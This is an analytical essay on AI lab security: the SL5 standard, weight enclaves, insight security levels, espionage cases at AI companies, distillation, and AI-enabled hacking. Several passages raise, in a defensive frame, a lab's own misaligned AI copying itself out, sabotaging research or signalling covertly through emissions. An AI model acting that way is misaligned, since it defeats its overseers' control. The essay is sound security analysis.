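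The task force planned defenses against OC5, RAND's top class of attacker, mainly for a company close to fully automated AI R&D. It wants to protect research methods and software, the data that goes into a model and the answers that come out, as well as the weights, and it counts sabotage as a threat alongside theft. It also treats a company's own AI as a possible insider, because a misaligned model might copy itself out or spoil the research, but the first version has no measures aimed specifically at this threat.

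The standard is an "overlay" on NIST SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Many entries in the catalogue have blanks for each organization to fill in. For example, one entry restricts unescorted access to a building but lets the organization choose who qualifies. The task force chose people with the highest of its own clearance levels. A company that already follows the catalogue can therefore see what SL5 adds.

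The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, as updated on June 4, 2026, has 43 controls in 10 families, including physical protection, personnel security and supply chain risk. The task force began with work that a company must plan years ahead. A company that met all 43 controls would still fall short of SL5, which also requires most of the controls in existing high-security standards. Later versions will map out those controls.

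In the task force's design, a company does its most sensitive research on a network with no outside connections. The network may include several sites, even an office in San Francisco, if encrypted links join them and every site follows the same rules. The network contains smaller isolated areas, called weight enclaves, for the systems that train, run or study the most capable models. Only tested and digitally signed code may run in an enclave, and nobody may write code there interactively. Experiments designed by an AI run outside the enclaves in a confined part of the wider network, so researchers can still try new ideas quickly.

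### Four requirements with long lead times

The buildings follow the rules for rooms in which US intelligence agencies handle secrets. Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, normally without windows, and people enter through two interlocking doors so that nobody can slip in behind them. Computers give off radio waves and draw power in patterns that spies can use to reconstruct data, and an advanced AI could conceivably vary these patterns to send messages. Shielding and a separate power system keep such signals from leaking out. Racks in a weight enclave have to weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion in power.

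Engineers need to design this shielding into the building. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), notes that security features are simpler and cheaper to include at the outset, and that some have to be there from the start. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, ordinary industry standards rarely recommend enough protection against leaking signals except for classified work. A company that follows them today may open a data center in 2028 that it cannot bring up to SL5.

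The AI chips need a stricter form of the confidential computing that RAND proposed for SL4, so that an intruder who takes over a server still cannot read the weights. The task force wants chips that control access to their own memory and encrypt whatever they send to one another. Nvidia's Blackwell chips fall short because they rely on a secure part of the main processor for some of this protection, and Nvidia doesn't promise that they will withstand physical attacks. Such features take years to develop, and a manufacturer has to include them before it finalizes a chip's design, so AI companies must ask for them while the chip is still being planned. The task force isn't sure that suitable chips will be available in time.

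Hardware enforces an egress limit on each enclave to slow the copying of weights. The task force has not settled on a number, and choosing one is hard because AI models doing research write so much text. Suppose 10,000 copies of a model each write 50 characters a second. A connection fast enough to carry all their text could also carry out a one-terabyte model in 23 days. With a lower limit, the company would have to keep most of the text inside the enclave and send out only results or finished plans.

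The cap also affects where a company builds. Each enclave must fit in a single facility, and companies must move large amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted drives. The task force acknowledges that this might make it impossible to train one model across several distant data centers, which would be expensive for a company to discover after choosing its sites.

The staff rules are meant to stop a foreign intelligence service from planting or recruiting an insider. They sort employees into five levels. Only people at the highest level may enter the secure rooms without an escort, and at least two authorized people must be present at all times, so a spy cannot work alone. Candidates fill out a background form modeled on the US government's, and those for the top two levels are also interviewed, as are their references. The company needs time to set up this vetting, find enough people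 who pass, and adapt its monitoring to privacy laws in states such as California and Illinois.

Even then, a private company can check only the records that are legally open to it. The task force doubts that this is enough against OC5 and says companies may need help from the government, perhaps under new laws. But in the May talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) said that government clearances take too long for the AI industry. Under the task force's draft, a company's own security chief certifies the buildings, and the task force leaves open how much assurance that provides.

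### SL5 optionality

The task force wants companies to have SL5 optionality, the ability to switch to SL5 quickly when they need it. It aims to make this possible by 2028/2029, with the switch taking no more than six months from the decision. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* gives a range of three to six months for the switch.

Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 work, recommends the same approach for the whole country. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo's essay for the Institute for Progress, argues that optionality does not in itself slow AI progress, because a company can develop protections without using them yet. This argument is more convincing for software and prototypes than for buildings and chips. A company cannot switch to SL5 in six months unless it has already put many suitable chips in shielded buildings and vetted the people who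 will run them.

Six months could also be a long time once AI speeds up research. A company that waits for proof that its AI can do its researchers' work before starting the switch would be only partly protected during those months. To be ready when its AI reaches that point, it would have to start about six months earlier, based on a forecast.

### Working backwards from AGI

To finish building for SL5 by the day AGI arrives, a company must decide to start at least one full building time earlier. Two and three years are reasonable assumptions for that time, though nobody has yet built for SL5. In May 2025, Thiergart said the task force wanted to make SL5 an option within three years, and Nevo planned for his national effort to take two to three years.

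| AGI arrives | Latest decision if building takes two years | Latest decision if building takes three years | Compared with the standard's 2028/2029 target |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | End of 2025 | End of 2024 | Target is too late, by up to two years |
| End of 2028 | End of 2026 | End of 2025 | In time only if companies meet the target in 2028 |
| End of 2030 | End of 2028 | End of 2027 | At least a year to spare |

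If the switch takes six months after the building work, every decision date moves six months earlier. To be ready for AGI at the end of 2028, a company with a two-year project would then have had to decide by the middle of 2026.

A company that has not started by early December 2026 is therefore too late to be ready for AGI in 2027, and has at most a few weeks left to start if AGI arrives in 2028. If AGI arrives at the end of 2030, the company has six months to two years left to start. But if the work takes five years, the example RAND gave in 2024, the company had to start by the end of 2025 to be ready even for AGI at the end of 2030.

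SL5 may be needed before AGI, because the standard is mainly for AI that automates research. OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A two-year project to protect it would have had to start in March 2026, the month the task force published the first version of the standard. The Institute for Security and Technology itself thinks that, on the default path, automated AI R&D will probably arrive before SL5.

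A partial solution may be available sooner. In 2024, RAND thought SL5 was not yet possible, but its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) concludes that developers can now use proven technology to build SL5 facilities that only run finished models. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts, uses one-way data links, and checks critical components with mathematical proofs. Operators have to accept limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND recommends such facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

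An AI company could move a finished research AI into one of these buildings, but would still have to train the next model somewhere else, and a spy could steal that model before the company moved it in. The design also still has to be turned into a building, and RAND advises starting on detailed plans and prototypes.

### How far AI could shorten the work

AI could make these dates less strict by doing some of the work. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), testimony given to a House subcommittee on June 4, 2026, describes how AI can find flaws in software, write and test fixes, and help rewrite old programs in safer languages. Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. There is plenty of this work to do, since a leading company may have up to billions of lines of code, according to Nevo.

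However, faster programming shortens the project only if the project is waiting on programming. Suppose the software takes two years and the buildings take three, and a company starts both on the same day. If AI makes the programming ten times faster, the software is ready in about ten weeks, but the company still waits three years for the buildings. AI might also speed up the design of a building or a chip, but it would do less to speed up a chip factory or an investigator who interviews a candidate's former colleagues. This supports Stein-Perlman's advice to begin with tasks that AI will not speed up much, which here means the physical work and the vetting.

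The company also has to trust the AI that works on its defenses. An attacker could plant code designed to fool AI reviewers, and the task force says the best available methods for detecting it do not stop sophisticated attackers. A company that rushes to write its security software with AI might finish on time but leave a hidden weakness in it.

### Why a company that pays alone falls behind

Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. He doesn't separate the extra cost of security from the cost of the chips and buildings, which would be high anyway. Better estimates may require a trial. In *After Mythos*, a policy memo for IAPS, Rosen and Covino recommend that the government and the industry build a small secure facility for running models, partly to find out what the security measures cost.

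If shielded walls or special chips delay a data center's opening, the lost time could cost the company more than the walls and chips themselves. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) modeled data center finances and found that how quickly a site gets power and opens affects returns more than energy prices or tax incentives do.

The protections also slow research once the company turns them on. Engineers have to wait for their code to be approved and for incoming data to be screened, and they cannot bring phones into the secure rooms or join video calls from them. Thiergart thought that separating information as strictly as secret government programs usually do would reduce the industry's productivity too much. She also doubted that leading engineers would agree to live next to a data center in the desert.

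If strict security slowed research by 20 percent, a figure chosen only for illustration, a company would lose about 2.4 months of progress in a year. American rivals two months behind would overtake it if they did not slow down. If all the American companies slowed down equally, their relative positions would stay the same, but Chinese companies would still catch up by 2.4 months. Rosen and Covino put the American lead over China at seven to eight months, so about five would remain. A theft could reduce the lead by more than the slowdown would, but every company has an incentive to let the others slow down first.

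A company also bears only part of the damage from poor security. Nevo gives the example of a foreign state that plants a hidden weakness in a model to exploit during a war. The company's profits don't suffer in peacetime, so it has little financial reason to spend heavily on preventing such sabotage.

### Proposals for sharing the burden

Nevo wants the US government to take on much of the work. The White House would coordinate a national sprint. DARPA, the military's research agency, would develop ways to harden software, while other agencies would fund tamper-resistant hardware and help AI companies screen employees. The NSA, the CIA and the military's Cyber Command would test important AI systems every quarter by attacking them with zero-days (software flaws unknown to the developer), break-ins and an insider's login. Few commercial testers could imitate a state attacker this closely.

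The government would also study whether an SL5 data center is feasible, then build small pilots that run models but do not train them. In an emergency, these pilots could house a model that turns out to be dangerous only after training. The government would own the full-scale facilities that followed, and partnerships with companies would operate them, much as they operate the Department of Energy's national laboratories.

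Shared facilities would address the coordination problem, because no company would have to pay for its own. But a company that moved its research into them would still work more slowly than one that didn't. Nevo leaves open whether the government should require, reward or permit the use of SL5.

Thiergart suggested rewarding companies that reach a certain security level, for example with cheaper power or exemptions from building regulations. If the Carnegie Endowment is right about delays, the exemptions could be especially attractive. Faster permits might make up for much of the time a company spends on security, at little direct cost to taxpayers.

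Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND report, looked at how the United States enforces security in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and compared four options for AI:

| Approach | Security achieved | Likelihood that companies comply | Burden on companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | High; can cover attacks by states | High | High |
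| Security approval for sales to the government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by the industry | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

These ratings are expert judgments. Mitch and colleagues interviewed few current employees of AI companies and lacked the data to determine which existing system produces the best security. Still, the table shows why the coordination problem is hard to solve voluntarily. If companies can decline a certificate, they will do so unless it is fairly easy to earn.

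In its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June, Anthropic (2026) proposed legal duties for companies that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Each company would have to protect its whole development environment against outsiders and insiders, test its defenses regularly, tell a government agency what kinds of weaknesses it found, and report any theft of model weights within 15 days.

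This would put all the large American developers under the same rule, but the rule wouldn't set a specific level of security. Anthropic cites sophisticated state actors as a reason for the duty, yet asks only for security "scaled to the consequences of compromise". Two companies could interpret that very differently, and the one that chose the cheaper interpretation would gain a competitive advantage. The proposed fines cover missing evaluations, missing safety frameworks, unreported incidents and false statements about compliance, but not weak security itself.

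Meserole, of the Frontier Model Forum, said he would not advocate specific policies. He described better information sharing, clearer guidance on what antitrust law allows companies to tell one another, and continued work on standards. He thought new AI capabilities did not require new kinds of security practices, and he stressed established ones such as access controls and monitoring. Those practices would help against many attackers, but he did not propose a security level for model weights or a way to pay for SL5.

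### What the law requires

US federal law comes closest to addressing attacks by foreign governments in its rules for protecting the US government's own secrets. Mitch and colleagues describe rules for contractors that hold classified information, and separate cybersecurity rules for defense contractors. These would normally apply to a company's weights only if the government classified the weights or if the weights contained information that a contract protects. No federal statute appears to set a security standard for privately developed weights in general.

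Federal guidance on AI is voluntary. NIST says organizations do not have to use its control overlays for AI systems. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft for NIST published in July 2026, covers the computers, networks and storage in AI data centers. It leaves the buildings, the supply chain and the staff to a separate effort, although these take longest to prepare.

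California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, including how they protect the weights of unreleased models from insiders and outsiders. Developers choose the protections themselves, and the law does not require them to be strong enough to stop a nation-state. Developers have to report a theft of weights only if it results in death or injury, so a spy agency could copy a model without the developer having to report it. Anthropic's proposal would remove this condition.

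The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the most capable general-purpose models and their physical infrastructure, whether or not anyone has been harmed. Companies can use the EU's voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Those that follow it must specify which attackers their security should stop, including insiders, outsiders who do not work for a state, and any other attackers they expect. A regulator could argue that a company with an AI researcher should expect states to attack it, but neither the Act nor the code specifies how well its defenses must withstand such attacks.

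## Protecting algorithmic insights from spies, departing staff and copying

Algorithmic insights, the methods and know-how for building better models, are harder to confine than model weights. Shielded buildings and limits on outgoing data work best for weights, which are large files that a company can keep in a few places. Spies can record a meeting in which researchers discuss insights, and employees who leave for a competitor remember them. A competitor can also use distillation to copy some of what the methods achieved without learning the methods.

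### Why methods are harder to guard than weights

RAND gives about 13 kilobits a second as an example of an egress limit for SL4, but that would barely slow the theft of insights. Dean compared a month's leaks with 10 kilobytes of knowledge, which would get through in about six seconds. A training system with 50,000 lines of code, or roughly 2 megabytes, would take about 20 minutes. People say some 9,000 words in a one-hour meeting, or about 50 kilobytes of text, and a spy in the room doesn't need the company's network to steal them.

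In RAND's report on insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider an insight's size, how many people need it for their work, what forms it exists in, and whether outsiders can infer it from a product. A subtle training trick may leave no visible trace in the finished model. But once a company sells a model that reasons at length before answering, competitors know that the approach works and can try to reproduce it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend, so a company cannot assume that its best ideas will be large enough to be hard to steal.

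An algorithmic insight may be in documents and people's memories as well as in code, so securing the code alone is not enough. The weights also reveal some of the methods used to produce them, so protecting the insights requires protecting the weights too.

The experts RAND consulted thought that even an amateur could plausibly obtain insights through a former employee. Some departing employees take files. In 2025, American prosecutors charged a Chinese national who they said had uploaded technical information from a large technology company and left to start a company. An employer can watch for uploads, take back laptops and remind departing staff of their confidentiality agreements, but it cannot erase what they remember, and they may not realize which parts of it are secret.

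### How RAND built its insight security levels

Ten experts attended RAND's May 2025 workshop in San Francisco, and ten more contributed separately. The researchers also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each.

The experts judged which attacks each class of attacker could carry out and how well various defenses would work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues combined the answers into scores for attackers and defenses, then compared them to produce "gap scores", which they used to adjust the draft levels. A level was too weak if attackers scored well against its measures, and possibly stricter than necessary if the defenses were far ahead. The gap scores compare hypothetical attackers with lists of measures, so they do not show the size of the gap at any real company.

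The panel knew more about spying and computer security than about AI research. RAND lists only one participant under AI research and one under AI safety. The panel's views on what attackers can do therefore deserve more weight than its views on how much the defenses would hinder researchers.

The study describes 44 attack routes, 38 of them from RAND's 2024 list for weights. Five of the six new ones involve seeing, hearing or remembering things:

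- recording devices inside a building
- surveillance from outside it
- looking over someone's shoulder
- drawing secrets out of an employee in conversation
- former employees

The sixth is to poison a model's training data so that the model later copies secrets to a place the attacker can reach. Looking over someone's shoulder is simple and often works. In a 2016 experiment at 46 companies, testers saw sensitive information in 91 percent of their attempts, about half the time within 15 minutes.

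The five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, use the same classes of attacker as RAND's scale for model weights. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it and builds on the measures for weights at the same level.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateurs | Keep test versions of models off the public internet; install software that detects intruders |
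| ISL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | Share sensitive research only with teams that need it; encrypt devices; train staff; follow a fixed procedure when people leave |
| ISL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Divide research into formal compartments; label documents by sensitivity; ban personal devices and removable drives; look for unusual behavior by employees |
| ISL4 | Standard operations by leading states | Separate compartments by encryption; require two people for access to the most sensitive insights; soundproof rooms and block radio signals; restrict foreign travel |
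| ISL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Work only in isolated, guarded facilities; employ people with security clearances; ban remote work; provide living quarters on site |

As with weights, RAND claims less for the top level than for the others.

### What compartments can and cannot do

The experts agreed that companies need compartmentalization, which means dividing research into parts and letting employees see only the parts they need. Its value depends on how many people share each part. Suppose 1,000 employees know a company's key insights and each has a 0.5 percent chance of being a spy, the starting rate in Dean's forecast. If all of them can see everything, there is a 99 percent chance that at least one spy can see everything.

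If the company instead puts these people into ten separate compartments of 100, each compartment has about a 39 percent chance of containing a spy, so the company should expect to lose about that share of its secrets. With 50 compartments of 20 people, the expected loss falls to about a tenth. But people who work in several compartments undo much of this benefit. With ten compartments, if everyone works in two, each compartment has 200 members and the expected loss rises to 63 percent. At ISL5, therefore, nobody in a top compartment may work in another one.

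AI tools can also leak information between compartments. A coding assistant with access to all of a company's code may suggest lines from a project the user isn't allowed to see. ISL4 rules out assistants that run on outside machines, but a company would still need to limit what its own assistants can read, perhaps by giving each compartment a separate assistant.

Some ISL4 measures are meant to catch spies who are already inside the company. A company can plant different false details in what it tells different employees, so that it can trace a leak to its source. It can also require people to take vacations, because whoever covers their job may notice irregularities.

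Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect ISL1 and ISL2 to cost little and think most leading developers may already have many of the measures. ISL3 is more demanding, but defense contractors and other regulated businesses already work under similar rules. A company might need government help to reach ISL4 or ISL5. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also think it may be impossible to isolate insights completely, because people have to discuss and use them, and that a company would struggle to detect an employee whom a state had trained and placed there. Compartmentalizing information limits what such a person can steal, and security clearances may keep some of them out.

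RAND's study describes what each security level requires but does not recommend any of them, including ISL5 for AGI. A company can use the scale to work out what it would need to protect a particular insight from a particular attacker, and it might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights. Some plans from early 2025 demanded SL4 or SL5 for insights before anyone had listed the measures involved, and the study fills that gap.

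### Spying on staff and offices

The most detailed public case has not yet gone to trial. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found a recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco on or about September 30. Someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it into the back of a television about two days earlier. Meetings in that room often covered unpublished research, product plans and dealings with the government. The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national who had worked at OpenAI as an engineer since July 2025, and prosecutors charged him with intercepting or attempting to intercept oral communications.

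According to the complaint, as reported in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (Tucker, 2026), cameras showed Alfozan near the room nearly a dozen times, although he had no authority to use it. After finding the device, OpenAI installed a camera in the room, which filmed him checking behind the television. The complaint also says that he left a bag containing a similar recorder in another room. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data, but that list does not include the conversations a recorder would capture.

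Prosecutors and the defense dispute whether a state was involved. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* reports prosecutors' allegations that Alfozan was in contact with the Saudi royal family and that a Saudi military official bought the tickets his wife and son used to leave the country. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) reports that his lawyer said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or working for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that their investigation was not over. On November 24, a judge allowed his release on a $1 million bond. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reported on December 3 that prosecutors would ask another judge that day to return him to custody.

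OpenAI called the recorder sophisticated and said it used advanced encryption. *OpenAI spy scandal marks new front in espionage* (Leavy, 2026) identified it as a $14 Chinese-made circuit board. Both descriptions could be right, because someone could have added encryption to a cheap board. An amateur on RAND's scale could afford the hardware but would not normally have an employee's access to the building. A company at ISL4 would ban outside devices from secure research areas and search for unknown wireless equipment. But it might not treat an executive meeting room as a research area, even if executives discuss research there.

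OpenAI found the device within days, but listening devices can go unnoticed for years. In 1945, the Soviet Union gave the American embassy in Moscow a carved wooden seal with one inside, and American intelligence did not discover it until 1952. The number of devices that companies find is therefore a poor guide to the number that spies have planted.

Before its shares began trading in November, Anthropic said in a filing with the US financial regulator that it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected this to continue (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). Many risks listed in such filings are hypothetical, but this had already happened. It is weaker evidence of espionage, since an applicant with a false identity may only want the salary. Anthropic also warned that states or competitors could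 pressure employees after they join, but it described this as a risk, not as something that had occurred.

Five unnamed people said that OpenAI employees had raised concerns about security even before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). Even if they are right, complaints from 2022 are weak evidence about OpenAI's security in 2026.

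### Restricted buildings, vetting and former spies

Much of what outsiders know about the companies' defenses also comes from unnamed people. The Financial Times reported on November 24, 2026, in an article Constantin summarizes, that OpenAI had hired from the CIA and used turnstiles and "tented spaces" to close off parts of its offices. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building that other staff cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need permission to visit. Anthropic recruited people from American intelligence agencies to watch for risks among its employees. For these reports, the newspaper cited a person familiar with each company's plans.

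Some of the companies' defenses are public. In August 2025, OpenAI hired Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, as its head of corporate security. Anthropic told the Financial Times that it vets staff strictly, controls their access and monitors them for insider risks. It also has a national security advisory council, whose members include a former deputy director of the CIA.

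By mid-November 2026, Anthropic had hired 33 people for counterintelligence work that year, up from 14 in 2025 and 9 in 2024, according to *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026). AI companies pay former spies up to $500,000. These figures are good evidence that companies now worry more about spies, but they don't measure how many spies the new staff can catch.

Closed buildings and staff monitoring resemble parts of ISL3 and ISL4. Their value depends on the other measures on the list, because a locked door does not protect an idea that employees also discuss in an ordinary chat program. After the arrest at OpenAI, researchers said that AI companies need tighter controls on what employees can access (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026, *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem*).

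Companies also depend on the government for information about foreign intelligence services. In November, after spying allegations involving the chip company Nvidia, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington’s defenses against tech espionage* that military investigators say they are helping companies guard against spies, but some executives complain that the help is often one-sided.

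### Copying a model through its answers

A company can copy some of a competitor's work without a spy or a break-in. In distillation, it sends the competitor's model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to respond in the same way. A million answers of 750 words each come to about 4.5 gigabytes of text, less than half a percent of the size of a one-terabyte model, and the developer sends them out on purpose. If the copier spreads its questions over thousands of accounts, each account may look like an ordinary customer's.

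In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA (the US government's cybersecurity agency) accused six companies based in China of distilling AI models on an industrial scale. The targets were Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). A large campaign does not necessarily produce a good copy, so its scale does not show how much the six companies gained.

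Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one case, of illicit distillation, involved Anthropic's most capable models, the Fable and Mythos classes. The hackers and fraudsters in the report used weaker models. Someone copying a model has good reason to target the strongest one available, while a weaker model is often enough for fraud.

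Distillation transfers a model's behavior on the kinds of questions the copier asks. The copier's model may learn to solve similar problems, and to follow similar steps if the answers show them. The copier does not get the training code, the chips or the record of failed experiments that showed the developer what to avoid. The copier also learns little about abilities it never tests.

The copier does not normally get the weights either. Researchers have recovered one component of some OpenAI models' weights through ordinary customer access, but RAND's experts disagreed widely about how far such attacks could go.

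Distillation is more useful for catching up with models on sale than for overtaking them. If a developer keeps its methods secret, it can use them to build its next model. A competitor that relies on distillation has to wait until that model is available to copy it, while a thief who has the methods doesn't. Developers can make copying harder by showing less of a model's reasoning or limiting how much each customer can use it, but both measures make the product worse for honest customers.

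### What secrecy costs

Secrecy about methods disrupts research more than secrecy about weights does. Most researchers can use a model without being able to copy its weights, but they have to know an idea to use it. They also often combine ideas from several areas, which strict compartments are designed to prevent. Two teams might spend months on the same failed experiment because neither is allowed to tell the other about it.

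RAND's experts disagreed about whether the protection is worth the expense, though both sides accepted that strong security would be expensive and mostly accepted that the threat was real. Some experts from conventional cybersecurity doubted that companies needed soundproofed or shielded rooms, while most of those from intelligence agencies considered them essential against states. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave the decision to each company, because it depends on how valuable an insight is and how long it will stay valuable. If competitors would discover an idea independently within three months, perfect secrecy would preserve the company's advantage for at most three months.

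The rules would also make hiring harder. At ISL4, employees report their relationships, submit publications for review and work remotely only from approved places. At ISL5, they may have to live on site. A researcher with several job offers could choose a company with fewer rules. Constant monitoring could also create new risks by making employees disgruntled, since disgruntled employees are among the insiders it is supposed to catch.

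Outsiders would find it harder to judge whether a company's AI is safe. Any evaluator who examines the training methods could leak them, so the company has both a security and a commercial reason to refuse access. Inside the company, fewer employees would know enough about the whole project to notice something was wrong. RAND includes whistleblower protection at ISL2, but an employee who sees only one part of the project may have little to report.

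Some methods improve both safety and capabilities, which makes it hard for a company to publish its safety methods and keep the rest secret. Reinforcement learning from human feedback made language models more useful and better at following instructions and refusing harmful requests. If its inventors had kept it secret, their competitors would have offered the public products that were weaker and harder to control.

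## How AI hacking changed the threat in 2026

RAND's security levels for weights and insights depend on what attackers can do as well as on a company's defenses. In 2026, AI models became good enough at hacking to give small groups some abilities that had once required a state. A company can therefore drop a level even if its defenses stay the same.

### How a fixed defense loses a level

For example, a company at SL1 installs software updates within about two weeks. The 2026 essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the time from discovering a software flaw to confirming a way to exploit it at 9.7 months in 2022 and 10 hours in 2026. In 2022, a company that took two weeks to install an update would typically have finished long before anyone could exploit the flaw. If attackers now need only 10 hours, the same company is exposed for more than 13 days.

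RAND's experts gave a criminal syndicate (OC3) a 20 to 40 percent chance of succeeding with a large stock of zero-days, and a standard state operation (OC4) a 60 to 80 percent chance. If AI lets anyone find such flaws cheaply, the syndicate's chances would move toward the state's. Defenses that RAND would have rated SL3 in 2024 might then no longer stop the syndicates that SL3 is meant to stop.

AI can substitute for a state's skilled staff and custom tools, but not for its legal cover, intercepted communications or agents who can get into a building. It helps most with the 15 of RAND's 38 attack routes that fall in the four categories mostly involving breaking into computers and accounts. It helps less with the 12 that involve physical access or human intelligence.

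### Criminals and spies who used AI

Anthropic concluded in its September 2026 misuse report that AI had "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-sponsored operations and individuals. An activist with stolen access keys, several criminals and a state spy each ran campaigns that would have required many skilled people a year earlier.

Some of the criminals were apparently affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. In one case, they started with a single stolen developer credential and gained full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Another affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

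A Russian espionage operation used AI agents to avoid detection. The agents checked whether security products recognized the spies' tools and rebuilt the ones that were recognized. Defenders used to slow such groups down by learning to recognize their tools, which forced the spies to write new ones. Now the spies may be able to replace their tools faster than defenders can learn to recognize them. RAND designed SL4 for attackers who can defeat detection software, but it expected only states to have that ability.

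Anthropic chose its most notable cases and could see only attackers who used its own models. People still picked the targets and reviewed the stolen data. The victims included ministries, drone manufacturers and an airline, so the cases are good evidence that attackers have become faster, but weaker evidence that they can beat the defenses around model weights.

The trend also complicates Anthropic's security promise. Its ASL-3 standard excluded about ten non-state groups able to build new attacks with zero-days. If AI lets many more groups do so, Anthropic must either exclude them too, which weakens the promise, or improve its defenses just to keep it.

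### What the strongest models can do

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. Its earlier ranges contained weaknesses that the testers had planted. No publicly released model finished The Last Ones, one of these earlier ranges, before April 2026. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had finished it in 6 of 10 attempts.

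AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a harder range that imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research and has no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reported that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). RAND's amateur attacker, with a budget of $1,000, could pay for nearly six such runs.

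An amateur could not have bought the same service, because AISI tested the models with their safeguards off. The range was also easier to attack than a well-run company. It had no security staff to respond, one Windows protection was off, and a misconfigured router gave the models more access than AISI intended. The models only had to obtain an administrator's scrambled password, which is a tiny amount of data. A thief who wants weights must also move terabytes out unnoticed, and AISI did not test whether the models could do this. But it thought that larger budgets, better tools or a human partner could improve the results.

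### How soon everyone can have these abilities

Developers of closed models can watch for hacking and ban the people responsible, but they can't do this with open-weight models, which anyone can download, alter and run privately. Once open models match today's best closed models, any attacker will be able to use the same abilities without supervision. The lag between open and closed models is therefore how long defenders have to prepare.

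AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put this lag at 4 to 7 months in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding software flaws and solving cryptography problems, with five attempts at each:

- 18 tasks for people with a technical background but little security experience
- 25 for people with about one to three years in security
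- 19 for people with three to ten years
- 8 for experts with more than ten years

It also ran each model ten times on The Last Ones, a 32-step attack that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours.

Two later measurements gave similar lags. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) used three new ranges with stronger defenses.

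| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model or level it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, 70 tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, 70 tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Barry, Epoch AI's index | GLM-5.3 | The best closed models of the time | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, three new ranges | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | About 5 months, counted to the release of the weights |

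AISI considers The Last Ones weaker evidence than the tasks, partly because it has few ranges. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on The Last Ones than a closed model released seven months earlier, but a full run cost only about $1.19 at DeepSeek's list price, compared with $85 for the Claude models.

A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. In a joint British and American test in July, Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

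OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. If open models stay 4 to 7 months behind, one will match its hacking ability between March and June 2027. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also expects comparable ability in open models during 2027, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). That leaves far less time than the two or three years a company might need to build for SL5.

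### What good practice still stops

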